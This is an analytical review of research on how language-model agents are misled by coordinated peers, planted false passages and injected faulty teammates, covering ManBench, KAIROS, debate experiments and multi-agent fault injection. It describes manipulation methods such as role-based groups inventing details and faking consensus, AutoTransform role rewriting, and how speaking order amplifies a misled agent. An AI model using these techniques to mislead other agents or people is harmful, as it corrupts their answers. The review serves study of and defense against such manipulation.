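Many people remember Nelson Mandela dying in prison in the 1980s, although he died in 2013. *When Agents "Misremember" Collectively* (Xu, An and colleagues, 2026) tests 13 language models for similar errors using ManBench, a benchmark of 4,838 multiple-choice questions. Each model answered alone, then again after reading messages from a group of agents that argued for a plausible wrong answer. In the generic group, the agents had no special roles and backed one another up with misleading evidence. In the role-based group, one agent stated the false answer, a second invented details, a third claimed that everyone agreed, a fourth posed as an expert, and a fifth expressed doubt before giving in.

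Xu and colleagues' main measure, the reality shift rate, is the harmful revision rate. It was higher with the role-based group than with the generic group for nine of the 13 models. It rose from 15.5% to 35.2% for Claude 4 Sonnet and from 46.0% to 56.0% for GPT-4o, but fell from 60.6% to 47.8% for DeepSeek-V3.1.

Generic groups misled GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku more as the groups grew. The models abandoned about 37% of their right answers with one agent and about 56% with seven, after which the effect levelled off. Role-based groups were most misleading with six agents and much less so with nine or more. Xu and colleagues think this drop occurred because a large coordinated group looks suspicious to the model. But the mix of roles also changed with group size, so the number of agents may not be the cause.

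To test whether the false answer lasted, the researchers condensed the discussion into a short summary of beliefs and asked the question again with only that summary in the prompt. This "memory" is text, and the model itself does not change. After a generic discussion, GPT-5's harmful revision rate fell from 27.4% to 3.0%, and Qwen3-235B's fell from 67.0% to 47.7%. Llama3.1-8B's rose from 61.7% to 85.1%, so a summary can mislead a model more than the discussion it came from.

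The results for summaries of role-based discussions are less reliable because two of the reported figures conflict. GPT-5 answered 17.63% of the questions wrongly when alone and reportedly lost only 1.67% of its right answers in this condition. Its error rate should therefore be at most 19.0%, but the paper reports 39.33%. Nine other models have the same conflict in this condition, but the results for the other three conditions do not.

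### Whether size protects

In the first version of KAIROS, larger models kept more of their right answers. Resistance rose from 67.2% to 74.1% between the 3B and 14B Qwen models, and from 64.1% to 68.1% between the 3B and 8B Llama models. The ICLR version added much larger models, and its abstract presents size as central to the explanation, describing larger models as more resilient. Without any remedy, though, the difference is modest. Models with up to 32 billion parameters had an average robustness of −5.65%, compared with −3.64% for larger ones. If both groups were right 60% of the time when answering alone, the smaller models would lose 3.4 percentage points of accuracy and the larger ones 2.2.

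ManBench gives less support to the idea that size protects. Its three Qwen3 models cover a thirtyfold range of sizes.

| Model | Wrong when alone | Harmful revision, generic group | Harmful revision, role-based group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 30.8% | 67.9% | 66.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 26.3% | 69.0% | 65.2% |
| Qwen3-235B | 25.5% | 67.0% | 68.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 20.8% | 40.3% | 49.1% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 20.5% | 15.5% | 35.2% |
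| GPT-5 | 17.6% | 27.4% | 31.0% |

Xu and colleagues compare harmful revision across model sizes by the share of right answers lost in at least one of the four group conditions. This share was almost the same in all three Qwen3 models, rising slightly from 89.3% for the smallest to 92.2% for the largest. It fell from 72.0% for Claude Haiku to 39.6% for Claude Sonnet, which the paper presents as a benefit of scale. But the Haiku model is from generation 3.5 and the listed Sonnet model is from generation 4, so newer training could explain the difference.

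When larger models resist peers better, they may just be surer of their answers. KAIROS provides some evidence for this in the trials where peers agreed with the model. Qwen2.5-7B kept only 81.0% of its right answers in one such comparison, while the 14B model kept at least 95.4%. The smaller model was changing right answers that nobody had disputed. This instability must explain some of its lower resistance overall, so a study that counts every abandoned answer as a response to peers will overstate how much size helps models resist them.

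A model's confidence doesn't fully explain how often a group misleads it, at least if accuracy is a fair guide to confidence. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet made almost the same number of errors alone, but the generic group misled Gemini more than twice as often as Claude. Alone, the models in ManBench got only 9.4% of general knowledge questions wrong, compared with half of the questions about history and events, but they lost similar shares of their right answers in the two categories (48.1% and 52.2%). Something other than knowledge of the answer must differ between models, and training is an obvious candidate.

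A fairer test would compare small and large models on questions where they are equally confident. KAIROS collects the entropies needed for this, but it splits answers into confident and unconfident at the median, which is too coarse. If each model has its own median, half of its answers count as confident however unsure the model is overall, so a "confident" answer from a 3B model could be less certain than an "unconfident" one from a 14B model.

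### Prompting a model to resist

The simplest remedy is to change the instructions. Song and colleagues tried an "empowered" prompt telling the model to be confident and judge peers critically, and a "reflective" prompt asking it to reconsider its answer. In the first version, models averaged 52.4% accuracy among peers with the empowered prompt and 48.2% with the reflective one, but both prompts tended to lower robustness. The reflective prompt improved robustness by 6% in Qwen2.5-7B and lowered it by up to 20% in the Llama models.

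The ICLR version, which adds larger models, reports a more favourable result for prompting. The empowered prompt raised the robustness of models above 32 billion parameters from −3.64% to +0.12%, so peers no longer lowered their accuracy on average. For smaller models, it lowered robustness from −5.65% to −11.25%. These opposite effects are much stronger evidence that size matters than the difference between the unprompted models. One explanation is that an instruction to judge critically helps only a model that can tell which answers are wrong.

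The two prompts in ManBench were more elaborate. "Cognitive anchoring" instructs the model to settle on an answer from its own knowledge, compare the group's claim with it and justify any change. "Source scrutiny" instructs it to look for persuasive roles in the conversation and treat unnaturally neat agreement as a sign of manipulation. With the role-based group, anchoring cut GPT-4o's harmful revision rate from 56.0% to 17.0%, and scrutiny cut it to 25.2%. The group was always wrong in these tests, so a prompt that made the model distrust every group would have scored equally well.

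### Training a model to resist

Song and colleagues also trained models on 10,000 separate questions in two ways. One was supervised fine-tuning, in which the models learned to reproduce prepared responses containing the correct answer, given prompts that included the quiz history and the peers' answers. These models averaged only 44.2% accuracy among peers, lower than with either prompt. They corrected 6.6 percentage points more of their errors but kept 16.3 points fewer of their right answers.

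The results suggest that fine-tuning taught the models to copy their peers. After training, Qwen2.5-7B kept all of its right answers when peers agreed with them. The 3B Llama model corrected 94.5% of its errors when peers gave the right answer, up from 44.1% before training. Against hard opponents, which never help, the fine-tuned models sometimes did worse than before.

The other method was reinforcement learning with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model writes several answers to the same question, and each gets a reward. Training then makes the answers that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. The best setup included peers in the training prompts, let the model reason freely and rewarded only a correct final answer. The model trained this way reached 65.6% accuracy alone and 60.7% with peers, a robustness of −7.5%. Making the model hold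 an internal debate before answering did not improve results. Training only on questions where the model had been unsure or wrong lowered robustness below that of the untrained model.

Accuracy and robustness can move in opposite directions even when the model responds to its peers in the same way. Suppose a model among peers keeps 70% of its right answers and corrects 30% of its wrong ones. If it is right half the time alone, its accuracy among peers is also 50%. If training raises its accuracy alone to 65% without changing either rate, its accuracy among peers becomes 0.65 × 0.7 + 0.35 × 0.3, or 56%. Robustness has fallen from zero to −13.8%, although the model is more accurate both alone and among peers. Something like this probably happened with GRPO, which left resistance within one percentage point of the untrained models and improved utility. Song and colleagues interpret the lower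 robustness as hidden brittleness, but the revision rates they report do not show that the trained models abandon right answers more often.

The conclusion about GRPO changed between versions. The August 2025 abstract stated that the best GRPO setup made models less robust than untrained ones, although the results section called its robustness comparable. The 2026 abstract reports that carefully configured GRPO improves both the robustness and the performance of smaller models. Part of this change may come from what "smaller" means. In the first version, training with peers in the prompts lowered the robustness of the 3B models by about 4% and raised that of the larger models by about as much. Those larger models had 7 to 14 billion parameters, so they would count as smaller in the later version, which sets the boundary at 32 billion.

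Xu and colleagues show that training a model to resist misleading peers can also make it answer wrongly when its peers are right. They fine-tuned Llama3.1-8B on examples of successful resistance, and its harmful revision rate with the role-based group fell from 99.5% to 18.2%. But when the group gave the correct answer, the model answered wrongly on 38.5% of the questions it had answered correctly alone. A model that ignored its peers would have kept nearly all of its correct answers, so this one seems to have learned to reject whatever the group said, even when the group agreed with it.

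Adding examples in which the group was helpful mostly fixed this. The model trained on both kinds of example gave up 21.5% of its right answers to the role-based group, but only 1.1% when the group was right. Xu and colleagues take this as evidence that the model can tell good guidance from bad. However, both figures count only questions the model had already answered correctly, so a model that never changed its answers would score close to zero on both. The trained model's beneficial revision rate would be needed to show that it can still learn from its peers.

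## A false passage given to some agents in a debate

Scripted peers never change their answers, so experiments with them cannot show what happens to an error when every agent can reconsider. Becker and colleagues ran live debates among three honest agents, of which none, one, two or all had read a false passage. They compared each debate with an exposure-matched baseline, a vote without discussion in which the same number of agents had read the passage.

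### The false passages

The passages come from MINT, a dataset of 10,278 passages for 1,142 questions taken from three existing tests. The task in WinoGrande is to choose which of two options fills a blank in a sentence, and in ETHICS it is to judge whether most people would consider an action ethical. In Complex Web Questions (CWQ), the task is to find facts that take several steps to work out, with no options to choose from. For each question, Llama-3.3-70B wrote a plain false statement meant to point to a wrong answer without naming it, then rewrote it in eight styles, including rumour, satire and propaganda.

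Many of the passages are weak. One question asks which country bordering Vietnam has the calling code 855, and the answer is Cambodia. The plain false fact for this question is that the country with code 856 has a cultural exchange programme with Vietnam, and that this confuses travellers. That might nudge a reader towards Laos, which has code 856, but it doesn't contradict the right answer.

Two other models, GPT-OSS-120B and GLM-4.7-Flash, therefore judged every passage. For CWQ and ETHICS, the debates used a question only if both judges agreed that its plain false fact contradicted the right answer and supported a wrong one. A general fact can rarely contradict the invented situations in WinoGrande sentences, so for WinoGrande the judges only had to agree that the passage supported the wrong option. This left 98 questions from CWQ, 114 from ETHICS and 183 from WinoGrande.

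The selected passages are much more misleading than the rest, at least on two of the tests. On ETHICS, they lowered the accuracy of a single GLM-4.7-Flash agent by 81 percentage points, compared with 27 for the passages that failed the check. For Llama-3.3, the drops were 57 and 14 points. But on CWQ, Llama-3.3 lost 13 points with the selected passages and 12 with the others. The debates therefore show how an effective false document affects a group, and an average false statement would probably do less harm.

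### One agent reading alone

The same three open-weight models also served as the agents. Before the debates, Becker and colleagues tested each model alone on all the questions, with and without a passage. The relevant false passage lowered accuracy by 12 to 43 points, depending on the model and the task.

Tests with four control texts show that extra text alone did not cause the drop in accuracy. A true passage supporting the right answer generally raised accuracy. The other three controls were a false passage written for a different question, an unrelated Wikipedia extract and filler sentences with no specific content. These changed accuracy by at most 6 points, except that GLM-4.7-Flash lost 19 points on ETHICS when it read the false passage written for a different question.

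The style of the false passage had little effect. Hoaxes were the most harmful and clickbait the least, but no style changed the odds of an error by more than about a third compared with stating the false fact plainly. Longer passages were slightly less harmful, whereas Ko and colleagues found that longer arguments from peers were more harmful.

The other two models also wrote false facts for the same questions. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each reader lost with each writer's passages.

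| Task | Reader | Written by Llama-3.3 | Written by GLM-4.7 | Written by GPT-OSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CWQ | Llama-3.3 | 12.6 | 15.4 | 19.4 |
| CWQ | GLM-4.7 | 15.7 | 24.6 | 26.0 |
| CWQ | GPT-OSS | 12.1 | 22.3 | 26.2 |
| ETHICS | Llama-3.3 | 26.9 | 35.5 | 32.5 |
| ETHICS | GLM-4.7 | 43.3 | 54.1 | 55.1 |
| ETHICS | GPT-OSS | 31.7 | 45.9 | 41.2 |
| WinoGrande | Llama-3.3 | 16.8 | 32.5 | 33.2 |
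| WinoGrande | GLM-4.7 | 29.3 | 49.9 | 50.3 |
| WinoGrande | GPT-OSS | 23.6 | 49.0 | 50.0 |

Llama-3.3 lost the fewest points as a reader in eight of the nine comparisons. Averaged over tasks and writers, it lost 25 points, compared with 34 for GPT-OSS and 39 for GLM-4.7. The writer mattered about as much as the reader. Readers lost an average of 24 points with passages by Llama-3.3 and 37 with passages by each of the other two models. Llama-3.3 may have written fewer statements that were actually false, since only 28% of its judged plain facts for CWQ passed the check, compared with 81% for GLM-4.7 and 51% for GPT-OSS.

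Llama-3.3's advantage over the other readers was smaller on passages it had written. It lost slightly more accuracy when GPT-OSS paraphrased those passages, so a preference for its own wording doesn't seem to be the reason.

### Debate against an equally exposed vote

The debates used the Llama-3.3 passages, and all three agents in a debate ran on the same model. Each exposed agent had the same false passage in its role description, with no warning that the passage might be wrong. The agents spoke in a fixed order, and the researchers chose the exposed positions at random. The first agent proposed an answer. Each later agent read the current draft and the recent messages, then either agreed or explained its disagreement and offered an improved answer.

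The researchers tried two decision rules. Under voting, the agents stated final answers after the third turn and then voted on them anonymously. If the vote tied, they took up to two more turns. Under consensus, the group's answer was the last speaker's.

The baseline was the most common of three independent answers from the same model, or the first answer if there was no majority.

When Llama-3.3 agents answered the ETHICS questions, the two unexposed agents protected the group from the false passage, and debate removed some of that protection. A single agent that had read the passage was right 33% of the time. With one such agent and two unexposed ones, the vote without discussion was right 88% of the time and the debate 81%. Without the vote as a baseline, debate would look like good protection.

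The next table shows debate's accuracy minus the baseline's accuracy, in percentage points. The first figure in each cell is for voting and the second is for consensus.

| Model | Task | One of three exposed | Two exposed | All three exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 | CWQ | −4 / −4 | −1 / +2 | +6 / +9 |
| Llama-3.3 | ETHICS | −7 / −20 | +21 / +21 | +11 / +17 |
| Llama-3.3 | WinoGrande | −8 / −8 | −7 / −5 | −7 / −5 |
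| GLM-4.7 | CWQ | +1 / +4 | +19 / +29 | +18 / +27 |
| GLM-4.7 | ETHICS | −7 / −15 | +21 / +24 | +24 / +28 |
| GLM-4.7 | WinoGrande | −2 / −5 | +14 / +15 | +5 / +12 |
| GPT-OSS | CWQ | 0 / −3 | +13 / +13 | +11 / +12 |
| GPT-OSS | ETHICS | −12 / −20 | +14 / +13 | +13 / +13 |
| GPT-OSS | WinoGrande | −6 / −12 | +12 / +12 | +10 / +9 |

With one exposed agent, debate was never significantly better than the baseline, and on ETHICS it was worse for every model. With two or three exposed agents, debate was usually better, by up to 24 points under voting and 29 under consensus. The smaller differences are uncertain, because each task has at most 183 questions and the study makes 72 such comparisons. For example, Llama-3.3 did worse with debate than the baseline on WinoGrande when two or three agents were exposed, but these differences are not significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

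When no agent had read a false passage, debate and the vote were statistically indistinguishable in 16 of 18 comparisons. The two exceptions were gains of 4 points for GPT-OSS on WinoGrande. This agrees with the theory in *Debate or Vote* (2025), which models agents as updating their beliefs from their peers' answers. Under its assumptions, an agent's belief in the correct answer is a martingale, meaning that its expected value stays the same from one round to the next. Debate can then change beliefs but does not improve them on average, and most of the benefit comes from the majority vote.

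That theory depends on a symmetry condition, which is that an agent's belief equals the average belief of its neighbours. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) discusses the theory alongside a second one, which gives conditions under which debate does beat a majority vote. The base model seems to affect which theory fits better. In *When Debate Helps* (2026), debate had little gain over voting with Qwen2.5-3B but a persistent gain with Qwen3-4B.

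### The sturdiest reader gained least

Llama-3.3 was usually the hardest model to mislead when it read alone, but it gained the least from discussion. Debate with voting raised its accuracy over the baseline by 4 points, averaged over the three tasks and the two levels of majority exposure, compared with 12 for GPT-OSS and 17 for GLM-4.7. However, Llama-3.3 gained more than GPT-OSS on ETHICS when two agents were exposed.

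One reason is that Llama-3.3 had less accuracy to recover. When all three agents were given the false passage on WinoGrande, the independent vote was right 59% of the time for Llama-3.3, 40% for GLM-4.7 and 38% for GPT-OSS. After debate, accuracy was 52%, 46% and 48%, respectively. Debate helped the two weaker models, seemed to hurt the strongest one, and left all three much closer in accuracy. On ETHICS, it narrowed the gap between the best and worst models from 12 points to 1.

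Testing each model alone on one false document could therefore overstate how much the choice of model matters in a debating group, and could even rank the models in the wrong order. On ETHICS, GLM-4.7 was by far the easiest model to mislead alone, but under voting its fully exposed debates were right slightly more often than the other two models' debates.

### How the false answer spreads

GPT-OSS's debates on WinoGrande are a typical example of how a false answer moves through a group with one exposed agent. The exposed agent gave the intended wrong answer in the first turn of 51% of the debates. In those debates, each unexposed agent disagreed with it 71% of the time, but with the other unexposed agent only 7% of the time.

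When an unexposed agent disagreed with the exposed one, it held the exposed agent's answer one turn later in 28% of cases. When it disagreed with its unexposed peer, this adoption rate was 71%. The exposed agent was therefore much less persuasive in any one disagreement, but it still changed more answers because unexposed agents disagreed with it 71% of the time and with each other only 7% of the time. Multiplying the disagreement rate by the adoption rate gives the chance that an unexposed agent switched to the other agent's answer, which was 0.71 × 0.28, or about 20%, for the exposed agent's answer and 0.07 × 0.71, or about 5%, for the unexposed peer's.

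The pattern was the same for the other models and tasks. Readers disagreed with the exposed agent 50 to 93% of the time and with an unexposed peer 7 to 39% of the time. Adoption rates were 10 to 32% for the exposed agent and 26 to 71% for the peer. Becker and colleagues also report 0.17 to 0.53 switches per debate towards the exposed agent and 0.03 to 0.15 towards the peer. These counts overstate the difference, because the exposed agent had two unexposed readers and the peer had only one.

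Part of the difference in adoption rates comes from which answers were true. An unexposed agent that disagreed with another usually had the right answer, so agents that adopted its answer may have recognised that it was correct. From the second turn to the third, the adoption rates no longer clearly differed. When one agent had read a true passage, its peers adopted its answer about as often as they adopted an uninformed agent's.

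Speaking order greatly affected how often peers adopted the exposed agent's answer. They did so in 24 to 62% of disagreements when that agent spoke last, 8 to 33% when it spoke second, and 0 to 17% when it spoke first.

These figures understate the exposed agent's influence when it speaks first. The other two agents then read its message before giving their first answers. The adoption rate misses any agent convinced at that point, because it counts only agents that still disagree with the exposed agent at the end of the turn. If the exposed agent speaks last, the others have not yet had a chance to respond to it when the turn ends. This early influence was probably small on WinoGrande, where unexposed agents gave the wrong answer in the first turn 16 to 20% of the time, compared with 13 to 16% in debates without a false passage.

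A fixed speaking position can also make an ordinary agent look persuasive. In another set of debates, where the exposed agent always spoke last, Llama-3.3 agents on CWQ adopted its answer 66% of the time and an unexposed peer's 6% of the time. When the exposed agent's speaking position was random, the rates were 32% and 39%.

### Why discussion helps some groups and hurts others

Over several turns, the answers of exposed and unexposed agents became more alike. On ETHICS, the share of unexposed agents holding the wrong answer rose from 16% in the first turn to 26–31% in the third, depending on the model, while the share of exposed agents holding it fell from 53–64% to 31–47%. If we take the midpoint of each range, about 30% of all agents held the wrong answer in the first turn and about 32% in the third. The averages were also nearly constant on the other two tasks.

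So discussion mostly spread wrong answers from the exposed agent to its peers. That is enough to make a vote unreliable, because voting corrects few errors when the agents tend to be right or wrong together. If they are always right or wrong together, the outcome is the same as picking one agent's first answer at random. In the earlier voting example, picking at random was worse than voting when one agent was exposed and better when three were. The debates show the same pattern.

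The consensus results on ETHICS come close to this extreme. With one exposed agent, picking one of three independent answers at random would give the right answer 66 to 70% of the time, depending on the model. The debates reached the right answer 65 to 71% of the time under consensus and 73 to 81% under voting.

But convergence explains only a small part of the gain when all three agents were exposed. On ETHICS, a single exposed GLM-4.7 agent was right 23% of the time and a vote among three was right 20%. Debate with voting reached 44%, far above the accuracy of a random pick. Debates in which all three agents were exposed beat a single exposed answer in eight of the nine combinations of model and task, by 6 to 21 points. The agents must therefore have corrected some errors or made fewer to begin with.

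The agents may have corrected errors because the passage didn't mislead all of them, and one that resisted it could explain its reasons to the others. *When Debate Helps* found that debate gained more over voting when there were more questions on which at least one agent's first answer was right but the vote was wrong. This could also account for the gains with two exposed agents, since the one unexposed agent often has the right answer but is outnumbered.

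Other differences between the debate and the baseline may also account for some of the gain. The passage was part of the agent's role description in the debates, but came at the end of the question in the baseline, where it may have had more influence. Debaters also had to explain their disagreements, while the ETHICS instructions otherwise asked for only a letter. A debate used 10,000 to 50,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that models process) per question, compared with 900 to 4,800 for the baseline.

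The gain doesn't seem to come from the number of votes, since a vote among 15 exposed GLM-4.7 answers was right only 15% of the time on ETHICS. However, the study did not test a single agent revising its own answer over several turns, so it doesn't show how much of the gain requires other agents.

### True passages

The researchers also gave a true passage to one or all three agents. On WinoGrande, giving one agent a true passage raised accuracy by 3 to 5 points, and giving one agent a false passage lowered it by 4 to 6. Giving all three agents a true passage raised accuracy by 5 to 8 points, and giving all three a false one lowered it by 17 to 23. One informed agent therefore produced 48 to 81% of the gain from three, while one misinformed agent produced 25 to 28% of the loss from three. These shares differ mainly because accuracy was already high and had little room to rise, so they are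 weak evidence that truth spreads better than falsehood.

### Voting or letting the last speaker decide

With one agent exposed to the false passage, voting was better than consensus by 7 to 13 points on ETHICS for every model, and by 6 points on WinoGrande for GPT-OSS. Under consensus the last speaker decided the answer, and the exposed agent spoke last in about a third of the debates. With all three agents exposed, consensus was as good as voting or better, by up to 9 points. The last speaker had read the whole exchange and could use its arguments, whereas voters chose from a list of final answers.

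Becker and colleagues conclude that designers should use voting when they expect a minority of agents to be exposed and consensus when they expect a majority. Their tests with five agents give this advice less support. On WinoGrande, consensus was at least as accurate as voting in all but two configurations, even when most agents were unexposed. GLM-4.7's results are misleading because the scoring program often failed to find an answer in its final response, so the agent lost its vote. For the other two models, the two rules differed by less than 4 points when one or two of the five agents were exposed. The case for voting with an exposed minority therefore depends mostly on the ETHICS results.

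If only one agent searches the web, an operator could also have it speak earlier, so that an agent that hasn't read the search results gives the final answer. The study did not test debates in which the speaking order changes between turns.

In the five-agent debates, a majority of unexposed agents rarely persuaded an exposed agent. Only 10 to 36% of the exposed agents that started with a wrong answer ended with the right one. For Llama-3.3, this share rose from 15% with two unexposed peers to 36% with four, but the other two models did not clearly benefit from a larger majority. The unexposed agents protected the group mainly by outvoting the exposed one, so a system without a vote loses much of this protection.

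### A one-sentence warning

The most effective remedy in the study was to add a sentence to every agent's instructions, warning that any extra information given to participants might be wrong and telling agents to check it against their own knowledge and the task. When all three agents received the false passage, the added sentence raised accuracy by 4 to 18 points under voting and by up to 28 points under consensus, where GPT-OSS rose from 45% to 73% on WinoGrande. The gain was statistically clear in eight of the nine combinations of model and task, all except Llama-3.3 on CWQ.

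The warning helped less when only one agent was exposed. Under voting, it raised accuracy by about 5 to 10 points on WinoGrande and by 9 points for GPT-OSS on ETHICS, and made no clear difference elsewhere. It helped most in fully exposed ETHICS debates, but these were still right only 54 to 64% of the time under voting, compared with 88 to 90% for debates without a false passage.

A warning could also make agents reject true information, as some prompts and training methods did in earlier experiments. Becker and colleagues tested this by adding the warning to debates with a true passage or no passage. Accuracy under voting changed by between −6 and +3 points, and none of the changes was statistically distinguishable from zero.

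This is better evidence than Xu and colleagues had for their prompts, which they tested only against groups that were wrong. But it doesn't show that the warning is harmless. On CWQ, where true passages helped most, giving one to all three agents raised accuracy by 14 to 16 points, and adding the warning lowered it by 3 to 6 points. If those estimates are right, the warning removed between a fifth and two fifths of the benefit, and 98 questions are too few to rule out a loss of that size. Under consensus, the warning also lowered GLM-4.7's accuracy on WinoGrande by 7 points when there was no passage.

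### A verifier that came too late

The researchers also tested a verifier, an extra agent that read the finished debate and listed claims the question did not support. The other agents received this list before their final answers and vote. With one exposed agent, the verifier changed 2 to 25% of the final answers but did not reliably improve them for any combination of model and task. On ETHICS, it lowered accuracy by 7 points for Llama-3.3 and 8 for GLM-4.7.

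The paper attributes this to timing, since the agents had already stated their solutions. The instructions may have made the problem worse by requiring agents to extract their final answer from their previous response without changing it, then vote among the remaining answers. Agents that had already converged had only one answer to vote for. The verifier also had to list every claim from outside the question, true or false, and the right answer on a factual test usually depends on outside knowledge. A reviewer that sees the work before other agents build on it, as in some software teams, has more opportunity to change the result.

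### Comparing the model, the exposure and the decision rule

The study varies all of these factors on the same questions, so their effects are directly comparable. The table gives the range of each effect across the three tasks. Where a comparison holds the model fixed, the range also covers the three models.

| Change | Other conditions | Effect on accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|
| No exposed agents to one | Same model, debate with voting | 3 to 15 lower |
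| No exposed agents to three | Same model, debate with voting | 14 to 47 lower |
| Worst model to best | Three exposed agents, vote without discussion | 12 to 22 higher |
| Worst model to best | Three exposed agents, debate with voting | 1 to 11 higher |
| Voting to consensus | Same model, one exposed agent, debate | 13 lower to 4 higher |
| Voting to consensus | Same model, three exposed agents, debate | 0 to 9 higher |
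| Adding the warning | Same model, three exposed agents, debate with voting | 4 to 18 higher |

Keeping the false passage from two of the three agents would have helped more than any change of model or decision rule in the study. Systems that put the same search results in every agent's context expose all the agents to any false passage in those results. Having agents search separately may help less if they find the same false page.

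The choice of model mattered a lot when exposed agents answered independently, but much less when they debated. After debate, it mattered about as much as the decision rule or one sentence in the prompt. Ordinary prompt wording could have an effect of similar size. When Llama-3.3 answered the CWQ questions alone and without a false passage, switching from its usual prompt to the debate baseline's prompt lowered its accuracy from 64% to 53%.

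The range across models would probably be wider with a more varied selection, since the study covers only three open-weight models and no frontier commercial ones. The smallest models in the conformity experiments abandoned correct answers far more often than larger ones, so a group of them might do much worse in these debates. Every debate used a single base model, so the results don't establish whether one Llama-3.3 agent would help two GLM-4.7 agents avoid errors or would adopt theirs.

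## A faulty agent in chains, flat teams and hierarchies

In Becker and colleagues' debates, every agent answered the same question, so the group could vote on the answers. In many products, each agent does a different part of the work. If a team's only programmer writes a bug, there is no second program to vote for, and whether the bug gets fixed depends on which agents read the code afterwards and what they can change. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, compared six existing systems by making one agent in each produce errors.

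### Six systems and two kinds of fault

Two of the systems are chains. MetaGPT uses five agents to imitate a software company, and Self-collaboration has an analyst, a coder and a tester. Two are flat, meaning that their agents only send two-way messages. Camel has a "user" that gives instructions and an "assistant" that carries them out. In SPP, a single model plays two to five characters. The last two are hierarchies, which Huang and colleagues define as any mix of one-way and two-way messages. MAD has two debaters and a judge, and AgentVerse has four agents, including a solver and a critic. MAD's single judge makes it closer to a converging graph than to a tree of managers and workers.

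The study scored the systems from 0 to 100 on each of four tasks: writing 164 short Python programs from the HumanEval test, solving 50 arithmetic problems with hidden traps, translating 100 Chinese sentences into English, and judging which of two chatbot answers was better in 80 cases with a known human verdict. Self-collaboration and SPP did only the programming task.

Huang and colleagues added errors in two ways. AutoTransform rewrites one agent's role description so that the agent seems to do its job while making subtle mistakes. AutoInject leaves the agent unchanged and alters its messages, by default changing a fifth of the lines or sentences in each message. Both methods used GPT-3.5 for the rewriting. The faulty agent was always one that did the work itself, such as the programmer, a debater or the solver, and the researchers did not warn its teammates.

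### Losses by structure

Without a faulty agent, the three structures performed almost equally well, averaging 53 to 56 points with GPT-3.5 and 67 to 68 with GPT-4o. The table shows how many points each lost when one agent was faulty.

| Base model | Source of the errors | Chain | Flat | Hierarchy | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Rewritten role | 17.4 | 10.4 | 6.4 | 11.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | Altered messages | 17.4 | 14.1 | 4.9 | 12.1 |
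| GPT-4o | Rewritten role | 37.1 | 10.6 | 7.0 | 18.2 |
| GPT-4o | Altered messages | 23.0 | 7.0 | 3.8 | 11.3 |
| Average | | 23.7 | 10.5 | 5.5 | 13.2 |

The bottom row gives the figures from the abstract of Huang and colleagues' published paper. The structures rank in the same order in every row. Their explanation is that a higher-level agent, such as MAD's judge, sees several versions of the same work and can pick a good one. Flat systems have no such agent, and agents in a chain also cannot send work back.

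Results with more severe errors support this explanation. When AutoInject changed 60% of the lines in every message from the faulty programmer, MAD still solved 47% of the programming problems and AgentVerse solved 38%. The other four systems solved between 7% and 18%.

Earlier versions of the paper give very different numbers. A 2025 preprint gives losses of 9.2% for hierarchies, 26.0% for flat systems and 31.2% for chains. These match the second row of the table when expressed as a share of each structure's original score, so the preprint and the published abstract summarise the same measurements differently. An even earlier version gave losses of 23.6% and 22.6% for hierarchies. No hierarchy in the table loses more than 12.1% of its original score, so either the results or the way of averaging them must have changed.

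### Differences between systems of the same shape

The experiment compares structures by comparing different products, which also differ in their roles, prompts, tools and number of agents. The programming results for each system show how much these other differences matter. They come from GPT-3.5 teams in which AutoInject introduced either logic errors, which leave the program runnable, or syntax errors, such as a missing colon.

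| System | Structure | Agents | No errors | Wrong logic | Invalid syntax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT | Chain | 5 | 50.0% | 26.8% | 29.3% |
| Self-collaboration | Chain | 3 | 76.2% | 40.9% | 75.6% |
| Camel | Flat | 2 | 62.2% | 29.3% | 42.7% |
| SPP | Flat | 2–5 | 65.2% | 34.8% | 28.7% |
| MAD | Hierarchy | 3 | 62.2% | 53.7% | 67.1% |
| AgentVerse | Hierarchy | 4 | 72.6% | 49.4% | 43.3% |

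With wrong logic, AgentVerse, a hierarchy, lost 23.2 points, the same as MetaGPT, a chain. Most of the hierarchies' advantage here comes from MAD, which lost only 8.5. MAD also best fits the explanation about several versions, because its second debater is honest and works on the same problem, whereas in AgentVerse the faulty agent is the solver.

With invalid syntax, the chains lost slightly less than the hierarchies, an average of 10.7 points compared with 12.2. Self-collaboration lost almost nothing, and Huang and colleagues note that it runs its code through an external compiler. A compiler catches syntax errors whatever the communication structure, so this result reflects the compiler rather than the chain structure.

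The teams also differ in size, so one faulty agent is half of Camel but only a fifth of MetaGPT. *ResMAS* (2026) reports that teams withstand random agent failures better when they have more agents and more links, and that the agents' prompts also matter. But size alone cannot explain the ranking, since MetaGPT has the most agents yet lost more of its score than either hierarchy.

The choice of tasks may also have widened the gap. Averaged over both base models and both kinds of fault, systems lost 14.3 points on programming, 7.6 on arithmetic, 1.9 on translation and 0.5 on judging chatbot answers. One chain and one flat system did only programming, while both hierarchies did all four tasks. If each result counted equally, programming would make up two fifths of the average for chains and of the average for flat systems, but a quarter of the average for hierarchies.

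Huang and colleagues attribute the differences between tasks to how much rigour each task requires, because a small mistake can break a program but barely affects a translation. Low starting scores may also limit how far a system's performance can fall. Even without a faulty agent, GPT-3.5 teams matched the human verdict on chatbot answers only 45% of the time, and guessing among "win", "tie" and "lose" would average 33%.

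Adding errors sometimes improved the result. In one Camel conversation, the added mistake was obvious, and the code already contained another that nobody had noticed. When the user agent asked for a correction, the assistant fixed both. Huang and colleagues also suggest that an unexpected error can restart a debate in which agents running on the same model have been repeating one another.

### Faults higher up

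The faulty agent in the main experiment was always a worker, so the 5.5-point loss for hierarchies was measured with a sound judge or critic. An earlier version of the paper also tested faults in the agents that give instructions, but only in a chain and a flat system. In MetaGPT, rewriting the product manager's role did more damage than rewriting the engineer's, and in Camel, rewriting the user's role did more damage than rewriting the assistant's. Camel's assistant is told to do what the user asks, so it rarely questioned a bad request.

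A faulty judge could do similar damage in a hierarchy, because its answer becomes the group's.

### Hierarchy or a second copy

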